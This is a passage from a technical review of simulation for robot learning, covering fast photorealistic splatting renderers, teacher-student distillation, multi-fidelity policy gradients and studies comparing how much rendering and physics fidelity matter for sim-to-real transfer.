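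*GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added objects that move. Each blob belongs to a rigid body, such as a cube or a segment of the robot's arm, and moves with it. The system draws 10,000 images per second at 640 × 480 across 2,048 environments on an RTX 4090. Only some of GaussGym's 100,000 steps produce an image, so GaussGym draws at most about twice as many images per second.

A robot arm trained by reinforcement learning on colour images picked up a cube in 18 of 20 real trials. Policies trained the same way in MuJoCo Playground, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill3, another fast simulator, failed every trial.

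This result doesn't rule out simpler renderers. The splatted scene was a reconstruction of the real test setup, while the other simulators drew the setup in their own style. Training also varied only the camera position and simple image properties such as brightness. Garcia and colleagues' policies also failed when trained with image adjustments alone, but worked well once the simulator varied the scene itself. A fairer test would randomise the scene in the simpler renderers in the same way.

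### What fast realistic renderers leave unsolved

GS-Playground can now build a scene from a single photograph in under five minutes, not counting the time it takes to remove surplus blobs. But the GaussGym results suggest that a policy that must work in many homes needs many captured homes, whereas a simple simulator can recolour one kitchen repeatedly. Splatting is therefore most attractive when the robot will work in one known place. If the policy will run in a richer simulator, a developer could probably fit blobs to images rendered there. Jia and colleagues successfully used rendered interiors as input to their own system.

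Lighting is harder to change. The program can easily brighten the whole image, but it can't switch on a lamp or move the sun. This matters because varied lighting was one of the most useful parts of DoorMan's training. The fixed lighting is more noticeable when objects move. When the robot lifts a kettle, the kettle keeps its old highlights and its shadow may remain on the worktop. Another network must also fill in the part of the worktop that the kettle hid in the photograph. Glass, shiny surfaces, cloth and liquids are also difficult.

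The blobs have no solid surface, so the physics needs a separate collision mesh. If that mesh puts the worktop 1 cm lower than it looks, the gripper will appear to sink into the worktop before it makes contact. The simulator also needs each object's mass and friction, which a realistic image doesn't provide. GaussGym gives every surface the same friction, and in GS-Playground the developer sets mass and friction or varies them at random.

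Scenes still have to be simplified to fit in memory. Storing a separate position and orientation for each of a million blobs in 2,048 environments would alone take about 57 GB. GS-Playground therefore keeps about 30% of the blobs in static scenes and as few as 10% in moving objects. Removing the rest, which is much like simplifying a mesh, made a single scene draw five times faster with a small loss of image quality.

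Each 640 × 480 colour image also takes up 0.92 MB of memory. The cube-picking policy collected 40 steps from each of 2,048 environments before every update. Storing those images at full size would take 75 GB per camera, about three times the memory of an RTX 4090. Developers must therefore shrink the images or store the output of a frozen encoder instead, as Jia and colleagues did for a robot dog that walks to a traffic cone.

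Splatting can still be slower than simple rendering. In the cube task that Zakka and colleagues timed, rendering took 11.5 of the 63.9 microseconds per frame. At GS-Playground's speed, rendering would take 100 microseconds, which would make training 2.4 times slower. Smaller images would reduce the slowdown, since GS-Playground's have 75 times as many pixels as the cube task's. Drawing a new image only every fifth step, as GaussGym does, would cut the average rendering time to 20 microseconds and make training only about 13% slower than with the simple renderer. With so small a slowdown, removing textures and shading is hard to justify if a suitable scan exists, but reducing the resolution still makes sense.

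## Learning without images first, then with full rendering

A realistic renderer that is too slow for a whole training run may still be practical for part of one. Much of what a robot learns doesn't depend on what things look like. To open a door, a humanoid has to learn that the door won't move until the handle turns, and how to keep its balance as the door swings. It can first learn this from the numbers stored in the simulator, with rendering switched off, and then learn to do it from a camera.

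*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot this way to carry objects between tables. It found that simulation typically runs at least ten times slower with rendering than without. Training used 16 GPUs for the stage without images and 64 for the stage with them.

### Training the teacher on exact state

DoorMan, the door-opening humanoid, learned in three stages. The first stage used PPO to train a teacher policy π_T(a | s). This teacher is called privileged because it received information that the real robot lacks, including the handle's exact position, the door's position, and the contact forces on the hands.

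Most of the trial and error happens in this stage. Xue and colleagues split the task into six steps, from walking up to the door to passing through it, and gave each step its own rewards. At first the teacher learned to avoid the handle, because clumsy grasps brought penalties for collisions and effort. The researchers therefore saved a snapshot of the simulator whenever a robot reached a new step, and started some later episodes from these snapshots. With a store of 100 snapshots, the teacher reached every step within about 1,700 training iterations. With 10 it took more than 4,000, and with none it failed to grasp the handle reliably. Rendering the failed grasps would have taken a lot of computation without helping the teacher learn.

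The finished teachers succeeded on 80–90% of simulated doors.

### Labelling the student's actions

In the second stage, a student policy π_S(a | o) learns to do the same from camera images and the robot's own joint and motion readings. DoorMan uses a method called DAgger, which repeats four steps:

1. The student acts in the rendered simulator.
2. The simulator passes the exact state at each moment to the teacher, which computes the action it would have taken there.
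3. The learning program adjusts the student's weights to bring its actions closer to the teacher's.
4. The student acts again with the new weights.

In VIRAL, the quantity to minimise is

imitation loss = average of |π_T(s) − π_S(o)|²

Every rendered frame therefore comes with a target action, whereas an agent learning from reward alone often finds out only much later whether an action helped.

If the teacher does all the acting during training, the student sees only well-executed attempts and doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. In VIRAL, Xue and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's attempts reduced the loss quickly but did poorly in a second simulator and on the robot. Letting the student act in half of the environments slowed learning slightly but made the policy much more reliable after deployment.

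DoorMan's students reached 50–70% success and then stopped improving.

### Why the students stalled

DoorMan's teacher receives the handle's position even when the robot's arm blocks the camera. It gains nothing by moving for a better view, so the student can't learn to do so by imitating it. *RAIL* (2026) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The teacher receives the contents of all the neighbouring cells, so it can move to the goal without turning to look.

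Suppose a kettle is out of sight in an alcove to the robot's left or right. The teacher turns 30 degrees towards the correct alcove. The student receives the same image either way, so the answer with the smallest squared error is the average of the two turns, which is straight ahead. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) states more generally that a student in this position can learn only the statistical average of the teacher's actions. A student that randomly turned left half the time and right half the time would still go to the wrong alcove in half the episodes.

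The robot could instead take one step forward and look into both alcoves. This might bring success close to 100%, but the imitation loss penalizes the step because the teacher never takes it.

### Fine-tuning by reward

In the third stage, DoorMan's student stops imitating and learns from reward, mainly a signal for whether it got through the door. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with others in the same group:

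advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Here Rᵢ is the return of attempt i. If six attempts out of ten succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each success gets an advantage of 0.82 and each failure gets −1.22. If all ten fail, the success signal is the same for all of them, so the student learns nothing from it. Imitation therefore has to come first, so that the student sometimes succeeds.

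Fine-tuning raised success to 80.8–85.8% in simulation, close to the teachers' level. The students learned to keep the handle in view and to place their hands where the camera could see them, behaviors the teachers had never demonstrated. With these behaviors, the camera could therefore supply enough information for the task. Some of the gain may come from extra training alone, since the comparison doesn't include a student that kept imitating for the same additional time.

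*PIVOT* (2026) follows the same order of teacher, student and reward for a pair of humanoids that handle objects together in confined spaces.

Another option is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student can produce. *RAIL* and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) restrict the teacher to information the student can also obtain. A teacher that isn't given the kettle's position would have to learn to look into the alcoves. It could learn this without rendering if the simulator revealed the position only when the kettle was in view.

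### Is the teacher necessary?

*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning on images from the start with a student that imitated a privileged teacher. Both methods had the same policy network and frozen DINOv3 encoder, and 150 GPU-hours of training. In the table, "direct" means reinforcement learning on images.

| Task | Direct: simulation | Direct: robot | Student: simulation | Student: robot |
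|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |

The students did almost as well in simulation, so missing information can't be the main reason they failed on the robot. But they were less robust than the direct policies. When Marangola and colleagues changed conditions in the simulator, for example by making objects heavier or shifting the camera image, the students lost about 42% of their success and the direct policies lost 14%.

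These students were never fine-tuned with reward, so the result is good evidence against stopping after imitation but weaker evidence against starting with a teacher. The direct method also used exact state during training, giving it to the value network instead of images. That network estimates future reward and isn't needed on the robot.

*ArtVIP* (2025) reports the opposite result for a robot arm that closes a bin. After 500,000 training iterations, a student of a privileged expert succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 24% for PPO on images, although the student also had extra image variation in training. Direct training may be too slow when rewards are hard to find. Even with exact state, VIRAL's teacher succeeded less than 10% of the time until episodes started from moments in human demonstrations, which raised its success rate to nearly 95%.

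### Moving from simple images to detailed ones

In a simpler schedule without a teacher, the agent trains on simplified images and then continues on detailed ones, much as Yin and colleagues proposed for image resolution. *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (2017) describes early policies from a low-fidelity simulator that failed on real camera images. After adapting on a small number of real images, such policies worked on a task where a robot arm reached for points in a plane.

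More detailed measurements are available for changes in physics and sensing. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) took a cube-picking policy that succeeded almost every time in simulation and continued training it on a real arm. The policy received positions instead of images, and on the real arm those positions came from a camera that had no valid view of the cube about 69% of the time. The success rate started at 40% and averaged 55% after 320 real attempts with ordinary PPO, with separate runs ranging from 30% to 70%.

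The policies' success in the simulator fell during this training, so they were losing some of their earlier skill. This does no harm if the simulator was only meant to prepare them for the detailed stage. But if the simple stage had a thousand kitchen layouts and the detailed stage has only five, the loss could matter a great deal, because the robot may forget how to handle the other layouts.

A policy can also lose its skill in both settings. In another experiment, simulated humanoids trained for 8,000 iterations with simplified physics and then for 8,000 more with detailed physics. When the detailed stage ran only 8 or 16 robots in parallel, instead of the usual 4,096, the average return fell to nearly zero. With so little data behind each update, the updates are mostly noise, and enough of them can ruin a good policy.

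With images, a developer can reduce these risks by keeping some plain frames in the training data and testing on both plain and detailed images. Training only the value network at first should also help, because a value network trained on plain images may give inaccurate estimates for detailed ones, which would push the policy towards the wrong actions.

Old shortcuts are harder to detect because they may still work, as "drive towards red" does if the detailed kitchen contains only one red object. They can also be slow to change, as the "colour policy" from the earlier kettle example shows. For a policy that chooses between left and right with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). With only the kettle in view, p is 0.993 and the product is 0.0066. With a red towel on the opposite side, p is 0.62 and the product is 0.235, so an episode with the towel changes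 the shape weight about 35 times as much on average. Adding realistic textures won't remove this shortcut unless the detailed scenes also include other red objects.

### Combining both kinds of episode in one update

A multi-fidelity policy gradient uses episodes from both simplified and detailed simulators throughout training. In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) estimate the gradient from detailed episodes and use simplified ones only to reduce the noise in that estimate.

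Let X_h be a number computed from one detailed (high-fidelity) episode, combining its rewards with the log-probabilities of its actions. The gradient of its average gives the policy update. Each detailed episode has a cheap twin that starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. The twin gives a corresponding number, X_l. Many additional cheap episodes provide its average, μ_l. The combined estimate is

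Z = X_h + c · (X_l − μ_l)

The term in brackets averages zero, so Z has the same average as X_h for any fixed c, however inaccurate the simplified simulator is. If the simplified twin did better than its average, μ_l, the detailed episode was probably lucky too, and a negative c corrects for some of that luck. For example, if X_h is 7, X_l is 5, μ_l is 3 and c is −0.8, then Z = 7 − 0.8 · (5 − 3) = 5.4.

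The best c is the one that gives Z the smallest variance. Treating μ_l as known,

Var(Z) = Var(X_h) + 2c · Cov(X_h, X_l) + c² · Var(X_l)

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c* = −Cov(X_h, X_l) / Var(X_l)

Substituting this value leaves

Var(Z) = Var(X_h) − Cov(X_h, X_l)² / Var(X_l) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(X_h)

where ρ is the correlation between X_h and X_l. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 1 − 0.64 = 36% of its original value. Getting the same reduction from detailed episodes alone would take 2.8 times as many. (Strictly, this is the variance of X before the program takes its gradient, so the noise in the update itself may not fall by exactly this factor.)

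Liu, Neary and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots by changing gravity or friction between the two simulators. With mild to moderate changes, the method beat training on the scarce detailed data alone in all eight settings for two of the robots, but made little difference for a third. With gravity five times as strong, the correlation between the simulators almost vanished, along with the benefit. When they reversed the sign of the simplified simulator's reward, an agent trained only on that reward learned to end the episode as fast as possible. The combined method still did better than detailed data alone, because a strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one.

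The 2026 paper adapts the method to PPO and sets c to zero whenever the measured correlation is too uncertain or the correction would add noise. On the real cube-picking arm, this version reached 91.7% success, compared with 55% for ordinary PPO with the same starting policy and number of real attempts.

### What images would require

These experiments vary physics, sensing or reward, but never the images, and the policy receives the same kind of state in both settings. But the formula for Z doesn't depend on what the policy receives, so the method could in principle combine plain and detailed images.

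Both renderers would have to produce images that the same network can process. The simplified simulator would also need to copy the starting state of each detailed episode, including the robot's pose, the kettle's position and the layout of the room. This is easy if the two simulators share their physics and differ only in rendering. The twin episodes would still diverge once the policy chose different actions for the two images. In their PPO version, Liu and colleagues reset the simplified twins to the detailed states every 24 steps in simulation, which keeps the correlation high but can introduce some bias.

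The correlation would depend on the policy as well as the renderers. If the robot finds the kettle in detailed images but wanders in plain ones, a twin's result is little help in predicting the result of the detailed episode. Training on both kinds of image first would probably help. A developer could then run a few hundred pairs and measure ρ before committing to the method.

### Splitting 100 GPU-hours

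The 36% figure assumes that cheap episodes cost nothing. In practice they use GPU time, and with images the network has to process them too. If m_h is the number of detailed frames and m_l the number of cheap ones, including the twins, an idealised version of the variance is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/m_h + ρ²/m_l

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues derive the best ratio for a fixed budget:

m_l / m_h = √[(w_h/w_l) · ρ²/(1 − ρ²)]

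where w_h and w_l are the costs of a detailed and a cheap frame. The ratio can't go below 1, because every detailed frame needs a twin.

Suppose a team has 100 GPU-hours, and that training processes 1,000 detailed frames or 10,000 simplified frames per second, including learning. At a correlation of 0.8, the best ratio is √(10 · 0.64/0.36) = 4.2 simplified frames for each detailed one. The team should spend about 70 hours on 253 million detailed frames and 30 hours on 1.07 billion simplified ones. The variance is then 73% of what it would be if the team spent all 100 hours on detailed frames, which would allow 360 million of them. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the formula gives when it ignores compute time.

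The table gives the same percentage for other speeds and correlations, using the best split for each combination. Where the percentage is above 100%, the team would do better to use only detailed frames.

| Speed of cheap frames | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 150% | 136% | 97% |
| 10 times as fast | 98% | 73% | 38% |
| 100 times as fast | 74% | 46% | 17% |

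If learning takes up most of the training time, removing textures may not even double the speed, so this method is hardly worth using. It is more attractive when the detailed frames come from a slow, realistic renderer or a physical robot.

The published results also depend on this difference in compute. With 8 detailed humanoids and 4,104 simplified ones, the PPO version matched ordinary PPO with 128 detailed humanoids. Replacing 120 detailed humanoids with 4,104 simplified ones saves compute only if each detailed one takes more than 34 times as much compute to simulate. A version that chooses the split automatically beat ordinary PPO in all 16 settings, at an assumed compute ratio of 10. But its total compute budget was 1.8 to 7.4 times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting a budget is better than using all of it on detailed data.

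The formula doesn't apply when the agent finishes training on simplified frames before moving to detailed ones, so a short trial is more useful. The team could save the policy after 10, 20 and 40 hours of simplified training, train each copy for 5 more hours on detailed images, and compare their scores on detailed scenes. If the 40-hour copy is hardly better than the 20-hour one, the team should switch at 20 hours and spend the remaining 80 hours on detailed frames.

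## How much fidelity transfer studies have found necessary

Devoting part of a budget to detailed frames makes sense only if the detail matters, and published studies seem to disagree about whether it does. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that a robot navigated better after training in a less faithful simulator, while Jin and colleagues found that robot arms worked better after training in a more faithful one. But the first study compared two kinds of physics, while the second mainly compared rendering and visual variety. The robots also had different tasks and learned in different ways, and only the first study accounted for the extra experience a faster simulator provides.

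### Kinematic simulation

A kinematic simulator moves a body directly to its next position without computing forces. Suppose a robot at position (x, y) with heading ψ drives forward at speed v and turns at rate ω. After a short time Δt,

new heading = ψ + ω · Δt

new x = x + v · cos(new heading) · Δt

new y = y + v · sin(new heading) · Δt

The simulator then checks whether the robot overlaps a wall. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses these equations to teach a small two-legged robot to find its way through a maze. It treats the robot as a circle with a 5 cm radius, and each step takes about a hundredth of the computation of a step with full physics.

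A force-based simulator computes the torque at every joint, the contact between each foot and the floor, and the resulting movement of the body. The robot can therefore slip, stumble or lag behind its commands, which never happens in a kinematic simulator.

A policy trained kinematically learns which way to go and how fast, but not how to move the robot's legs. On the real robot, a separate controller turns each commanded velocity into steps. Many commercial robots come with such a controller, but manufacturers often don't disclose how it works, so a force-based simulator can't reproduce it exactly.

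### Spot in an office lobby

Truong and colleagues trained policies for three four-legged robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. The task was PointGoal navigation, in which a robot must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building. The policy received a depth image and chose a velocity once per second. In the kinematic version, the simulator moved the robot straight to the resulting position, or left it in place if it would have hit something. In the force-based version, a walking controller computed joint torques 240 times per second.

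Both versions used depth images from the same collection of more than a thousand scanned interiors. The study therefore tested simplified physics and provides no evidence about removing textures.

Kinematic training was much faster. In one comparison with A1, the kinematic policies collected about 23 times as many steps per day as the force-based ones (500 million in three days, compared with 50 million in seven). When Truong and colleagues tested both in the force-based simulator, the kinematic policies succeeded 12 percentage points more often, although they had never trained with those physics.

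They then tested Spot in a 325 m² office lobby with sofas, tables and bookshelves. Each training method produced three policies, and each policy attempted the same five routes, which averaged 10 metres. In the table, a near-collision means Spot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. Its built-in collision avoidance took over at 10 cm.

| Physics and simulator in training | Success on the robot | SPL | Commands per episode | Near-collisions per episode |
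|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-based, Habitat | 40% | 0.282 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Force-based, iGibson | 67% | 0.466 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 100% | 0.827 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Kinematic, iGibson | 100% | 0.832 | 33.1 | 4.5 |

The kinematic policies from each simulator reached the goal in 15 of 15 episodes. The paper reports a 67.7% success rate for the force-based iGibson policies, which doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 15 (10 would be 66.7%). The force-based policies tended to command low speeds and get stuck near obstacles.

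### Why the force-based policies did worse

Truong and colleagues give two reasons: the force-based policies had less experience, and they had adapted to details of the simulated physics that the real robot didn't share. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the second problem more generally. A policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors, and a simulator that models more physics has more places for such errors.

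In this case the force-based simulator was detailed but didn't match the real robot's walking controller. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish the controller for its Spot robot, so Truong and colleagues trained with a different one. Their simulated controller could become unstable at high speeds, which would teach a policy to go slowly, whereas the real Spot remained stable. The kinematic simulator simply moved the robot as commanded, which is nearly how Spot behaved with its own controller.

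The mismatch doesn't fully explain the result. Truong and colleagues also tested policies with the walking controller from force-based training. AlienGo policies trained in Habitat succeeded 68.9% of the time after kinematic training and 45.4% after force-based training. The force-based policies did worse even though they had trained with that controller, which suggests that they lacked experience.

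It is harder to say how much each cause contributed, because no comparison gave both kinds of policy the same number of steps. The paper also describes both as trained to convergence, which fits poorly with the idea that the force-based policies needed more practice. Those policies may only have appeared to level off, since fifty million steps is very little for this task. The navigation agents described earlier used 2.5 billion frames for it.

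Spot's good results also depended on its own controller and collision avoidance. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that robots with poorer controllers may need a better model of motion errors, and that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers requires detailed physics.

The speed advantage may be smaller today. The 2022 experiment ran its physics on ordinary processors, whereas newer simulators such as MuJoCo Playground compute forces for thousands of robots at once on a GPU. If the experiment were repeated, simulating forces might reduce the experience agents collect in a given time by much less than it did then, though the problem of an unknown controller would remain.

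### When navigation needs realistic motion

Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* that research on simulated navigation has concentrated on photorealistic images and varied scenes and given too little attention to how robots really move. Their laboratory, NAVER LABS Europe, concludes in *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* that "physics clearly matters", and reports that training with realistic motion encourages a policy to predict where the robot will be next and then correct the prediction.

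The disagreement is partly about speed. According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, agents usually avoid the problem of realistic motion by taking small steps or stopping to look, which makes them slow. Spot was limited to 0.5 metres per second in the lobby tests. If a robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is

distance = v² / (2 · 1)

or 12.5 cm at 0.5 metres per second and 2 metres at 2 metres per second. A kinematic simulator that applies each new speed instantly gives a stopping distance of zero. This error hardly matters to a slow robot in a lobby, but a fast one would drive into the furniture.

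Wang and colleagues ran policies from FlashNav, the flat-map simulator that trains navigation policies in under a minute, on four real robots, including a humanoid and a robot with an F-shaped body. Each robot reached its goal in all five attempts among stationary obstacles. But when they tested a simulated robot at up to 2 metres per second on a separate benchmark, they halved its top speed whenever an obstacle was within 2.2 metres, to reduce the risk of collisions from delayed commands.

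FlashNav also shows that a very simple simulator can be accurate about the few things a task depends on. Its simulator has no forces, textures or third dimension, but it models each robot's outline closely enough for the F-shaped robot to use the gaps in its own body. On the real robots, software converts three-dimensional sensor readings into flat distance scans like those in training, so the policy never receives the detail that the simulator leaves out.

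Making simulated motion more realistic can improve transfer, and it doesn't require a force-based simulator. Truong and colleagues sent a real Spot robot random velocity commands in an empty room and recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual velocities. They then added random errors of the same size to kinematic training in Habitat, with almost no loss of speed. SPL on the robot rose from 0.827 to 0.888 when they measured forward, sideways and turning errors together, and to 0.878 when they measured each separately. Bono and colleagues also found that simulating errors in the robot's estimate of its own position narrowed the gap between simulation and reality.

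### Five billion steps in Galactic

Navigation needs little contact with objects, so it is an easy case for kinematic simulation. Berges and colleagues applied kinematic simulation to a harder task in Galactic, their household-robot simulator. A robot with a wheeled base and one arm had to find an object at given coordinates, pick it up and place it within 15 cm of a target, in a home with 29 other loose objects.

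Galactic simplifies nearly every physical interaction. It represents the robot's body as spheres, movable objects as boxes, and walls and furniture as a grid with 3 cm spacing. If the policy triggers a grasp when the tip of the arm is within 3 cm of an object, the object sticks to the arm. When the policy releases the object, the simulator places it on the surface below without simulating falling, bouncing or rolling.

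Berges and colleagues used comparable hardware to train one policy in Galactic and another in Habitat 2.0, which computes forces. They then tested both in Habitat 2.0. The table gives success rates on episodes that neither policy had seen.

| Training simulator | Training time | Steps | Success in Galactic | Success in Habitat 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactic | 46 hours | 5 billion | 86.7% | 26.4% |
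| Habitat 2.0 | 50 hours | about 200 million | not tested | 0.0% |

The Galactic policy's success rate fell by more than two thirds in the transfer, but it still did better than the policy trained in the target simulator, Habitat 2.0, which had a success rate of zero. That result doesn't mean that Habitat 2.0 is unsuitable for training. After 200 million steps, its policy picked up the object about 80% of the time and its reward was still rising, but it hadn't learned to put the object down in the right place. Berges and colleagues estimate that 5 billion steps in Habitat 2.0 would take 46 days. Training for that long might well produce a better policy than Galactic's.

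Berges and colleagues tested whether success dropped from 86.7% to 26.4% because the arm in a force-based simulator lags behind its commands. When they moved the arm kinematically in Habitat 2.0 as well, success rose only to 29.7%, recovering 3 of the 60 lost points, so most of the loss must come from other differences. In Galactic, the robot's base slides aside when its arm hits something, whereas in Habitat 2.0 the arm can get caught on the furniture and released objects can roll away. The two simulators load the same homes and objects but draw them with different renderers, so part of the loss may be visual.

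This transfer was between simulators, so it gives no success rate for a real robot. It is still good evidence that a policy with a large transfer gap can be the better one to deploy.

### Three levels of rendering

Jin and colleagues made the strongest recent case for fidelity, with more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements. They trained it, without any real images, to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks: pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

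The rendering test used training images at three levels of quality and kept everything else the same, including random changes to the background, lighting, clutter, camera position and table height. The low level used ordinary rendering without ray tracing. The medium level traced four light paths per pixel, with up to four bounces each. The high level traced 32 paths per pixel, with up to eight bounces each, and then removed the remaining grain. A further version kept the high-quality images but distorted the physics by cutting gravity to about 0.5% of its normal strength and friction to 0.2%, and by making objects bouncier.

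The table gives success on the real robot, calculated from the counts for each test condition.

| Task | Low rendering | Medium rendering | High rendering | High rendering, distorted physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the bell | 13% | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Place the cup | 15% | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| Hit the block | 0% | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Stack the bowls | 42% | 55% | 63% | 59% |
| Pick up the bottles | 6% | 19% | 24% | 12% |
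| Mean | 15% | 30% | 38% | 30% |

Going beyond medium rendering raised mean success by 8 points, a quarter of its medium value. Jin and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which is fair for the bell, where success rose by only 3 points. But success with the cup rose by 18 points over 520 trials at each level, far too much to put down to chance. The first step up in rendering added more, 15 points, but the second could still be worthwhile.

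It is less clear which part of the rendering helped. Tracing only four light paths per pixel leaves visible grain, so part of the high level's advantage may have come from cleaner images rather than more realistic light. All three levels also kept their textures and detailed objects. Even the low level was richer than many of the simulators described in earlier sections, so the comparison didn't test what happens when a developer removes surface detail altogether. DoorMan's comparison with grey surfaces comes closer to testing this, but it also changed how much the surfaces and lighting varied.

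The distorted physics, with almost no gravity, reduced performance surprisingly little, and Jin and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity matters more than physical fidelity for these models. The effect may have been small largely because the policy learned by imitation. It copies the movements in its demonstrations, and a sensible reach towards a cup looks much the same whatever the strength of gravity. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, so in the same simulator it might discover that it can nudge a cup and let it glide to the coaster, which would earn full reward there but fail on a real table. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can do without accurate physics.

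Even for imitation, the effect of distorting the physics varied between tasks. The hammer and bottle policies lost half or more of their successes, but the bowl policy lost only 6%.

### Camera position, table height and reinforcement learning

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues varied one property of the simulated scenes at a time. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rate on the real robot was 7% with no variation in training. Varying only the clutter raised it to 8%, lighting to 13%, backgrounds to 15%, camera positions to 21% and table heights to 27%. Varying all five together raised it to 38%.

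The two most useful changes were small shifts of the camera, by at most 1 cm, and of the table, by at most 3 cm, whereas the backgrounds came from a library of 11,000 textures. The shifts probably helped because a policy trained with a fixed camera and table can learn an exact link between a position in the image and a set of joint angles. If someone then mounts the real camera a centimetre too far to the left, every reach will be slightly off. Small random shifts in training make the policy less dependent on that link.

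This suggests checking the positions of the camera and furniture before the table's texture when simplifying a simulator. The ranking can change with how often each factor varies, though. When Jin and colleagues changed the background at every frame instead of once per episode, average success rose from 15% to 21%, the same as with a camera that moved once per episode. Changing the lighting at every frame added only about 1 point.

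The study also tested reinforcement learning, using a version of the model with a different output format. With imitation alone and no variation, this version succeeded on the real robot 5.6% of the time, and it never succeeded on three of the tasks. Reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator raised the success rate to 33.4%, and adding variation raised it to 42.8%.

The gain without variation is striking because the simulator's appearance became no more realistic or diverse. The policy presumably practised in many more situations than its 100 demonstrations covered, including those that followed its own mistakes. Practice in an imperfect simulator can therefore improve transfer about as much as a large increase in visual variety. But this experiment didn't compare rendering levels, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning needs better images than one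 trained by imitation, or can work with worse ones.

More training in simulation can also make transfer worse. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) tested robots that search homes for a type of object that they must recognise by its appearance. For policies that map images directly to actions, further reinforcement learning improved results in the simulator but worsened them on the robot.

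### Tasks that depend on contact

The case for accurate physics is strongest when the robot has to push, squeeze or bend something. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position. They replaced the real world with a second simulator so they could control exactly how it differed from the first. The second simulator had warmer light, shadows and more complete physics than the first, which ignored momentum. They trained each policy to imitate 50 demonstrations from the second simulator and 2,000 from the first.

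Matching the simpler simulator's physics to the target's improved success by 15.5%, but matching only the rendering slightly reduced it. Wei and colleagues found that good policies used the difference in appearance to identify the simulator, because the block moved differently in each and so required different actions. Once the physics matched, matching the rendering also helped.

When training mixes plain and detailed frames from two simulators that also differ in physics, a policy that can't distinguish the simulators must learn behavior that compromises between them. Giving the policy an explicit label for each simulator recovered the performance lost to this compromise.

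Differences in task and training may explain why Wei and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who found that rendering mattered more. A pushed block slides and turns according to friction, so an error in the physics changes the right action at every moment. Wei and colleagues' policies had also learned from images of the target, whereas Jin and colleagues' policies had never trained on a real image.

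The appearance of simulated images can still matter when some real images are available. Wang and colleagues tested DemoFoundry, the system that turns simulated recordings into realistic video, starting from 50 real demonstrations per task. With these alone, one type of policy succeeded 48.9% of the time. Adding 100 demonstrations with plain simulated images left that rate almost unchanged at 47.8%, while adding 100 with realistic video raised it to 72.2%. For a larger pretrained policy, the corresponding rates were 62.2%, 63.3% and 82.2%. Wei and colleagues' two simulators looked much more alike to begin with, which may be why closing the remaining visual gap helped so little.

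Some physical effects are missing from standard simulators. *PhyVisGen* (2026) compared the outline of a real soft gripper with its simulated outline during the same movements. It divided their overlapping area by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 100%. The widely used simulator Isaac Sim scored below 60%. A policy that relies on how the fingers bend around an object can't learn this bending correctly from such a simulator, however many steps it takes.

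*Physical AI* reports a similar division between tasks. Walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots, with the help of randomised physics and motor models learned from measurements. Tasks that depend on contact, soft materials or vision usually still need some real data.

A simulator can also match reality closely in some respects and not in others. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combines real demonstrations with reinforcement learning in simulation. It doesn't match the simulator's textures and lighting to the real ones, because the policy learns what things look like from the real demonstrations. It does match the robot's motion, with the simulated gripper following a recorded real movement to within about 2 cm.

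### Equal time and equal data

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study kept equal.

| Study | What differed between simulators | What stayed equal or similar | How policies learned | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Physics | Hardware and, in most tests, training time | Reinforcement learning | Simple physics |
| Berges and colleagues | Physics and renderer | Hardware and training time | Reinforcement learning | Simple physics |
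| Jin and colleagues | Rendering or physics | 100 demonstrations per task | Imitation | Realistic rendering and physics |
| Wei and colleagues | Rendering or physics | 2,050 demonstrations | Imitation | Accurate physics, without identical rendering |

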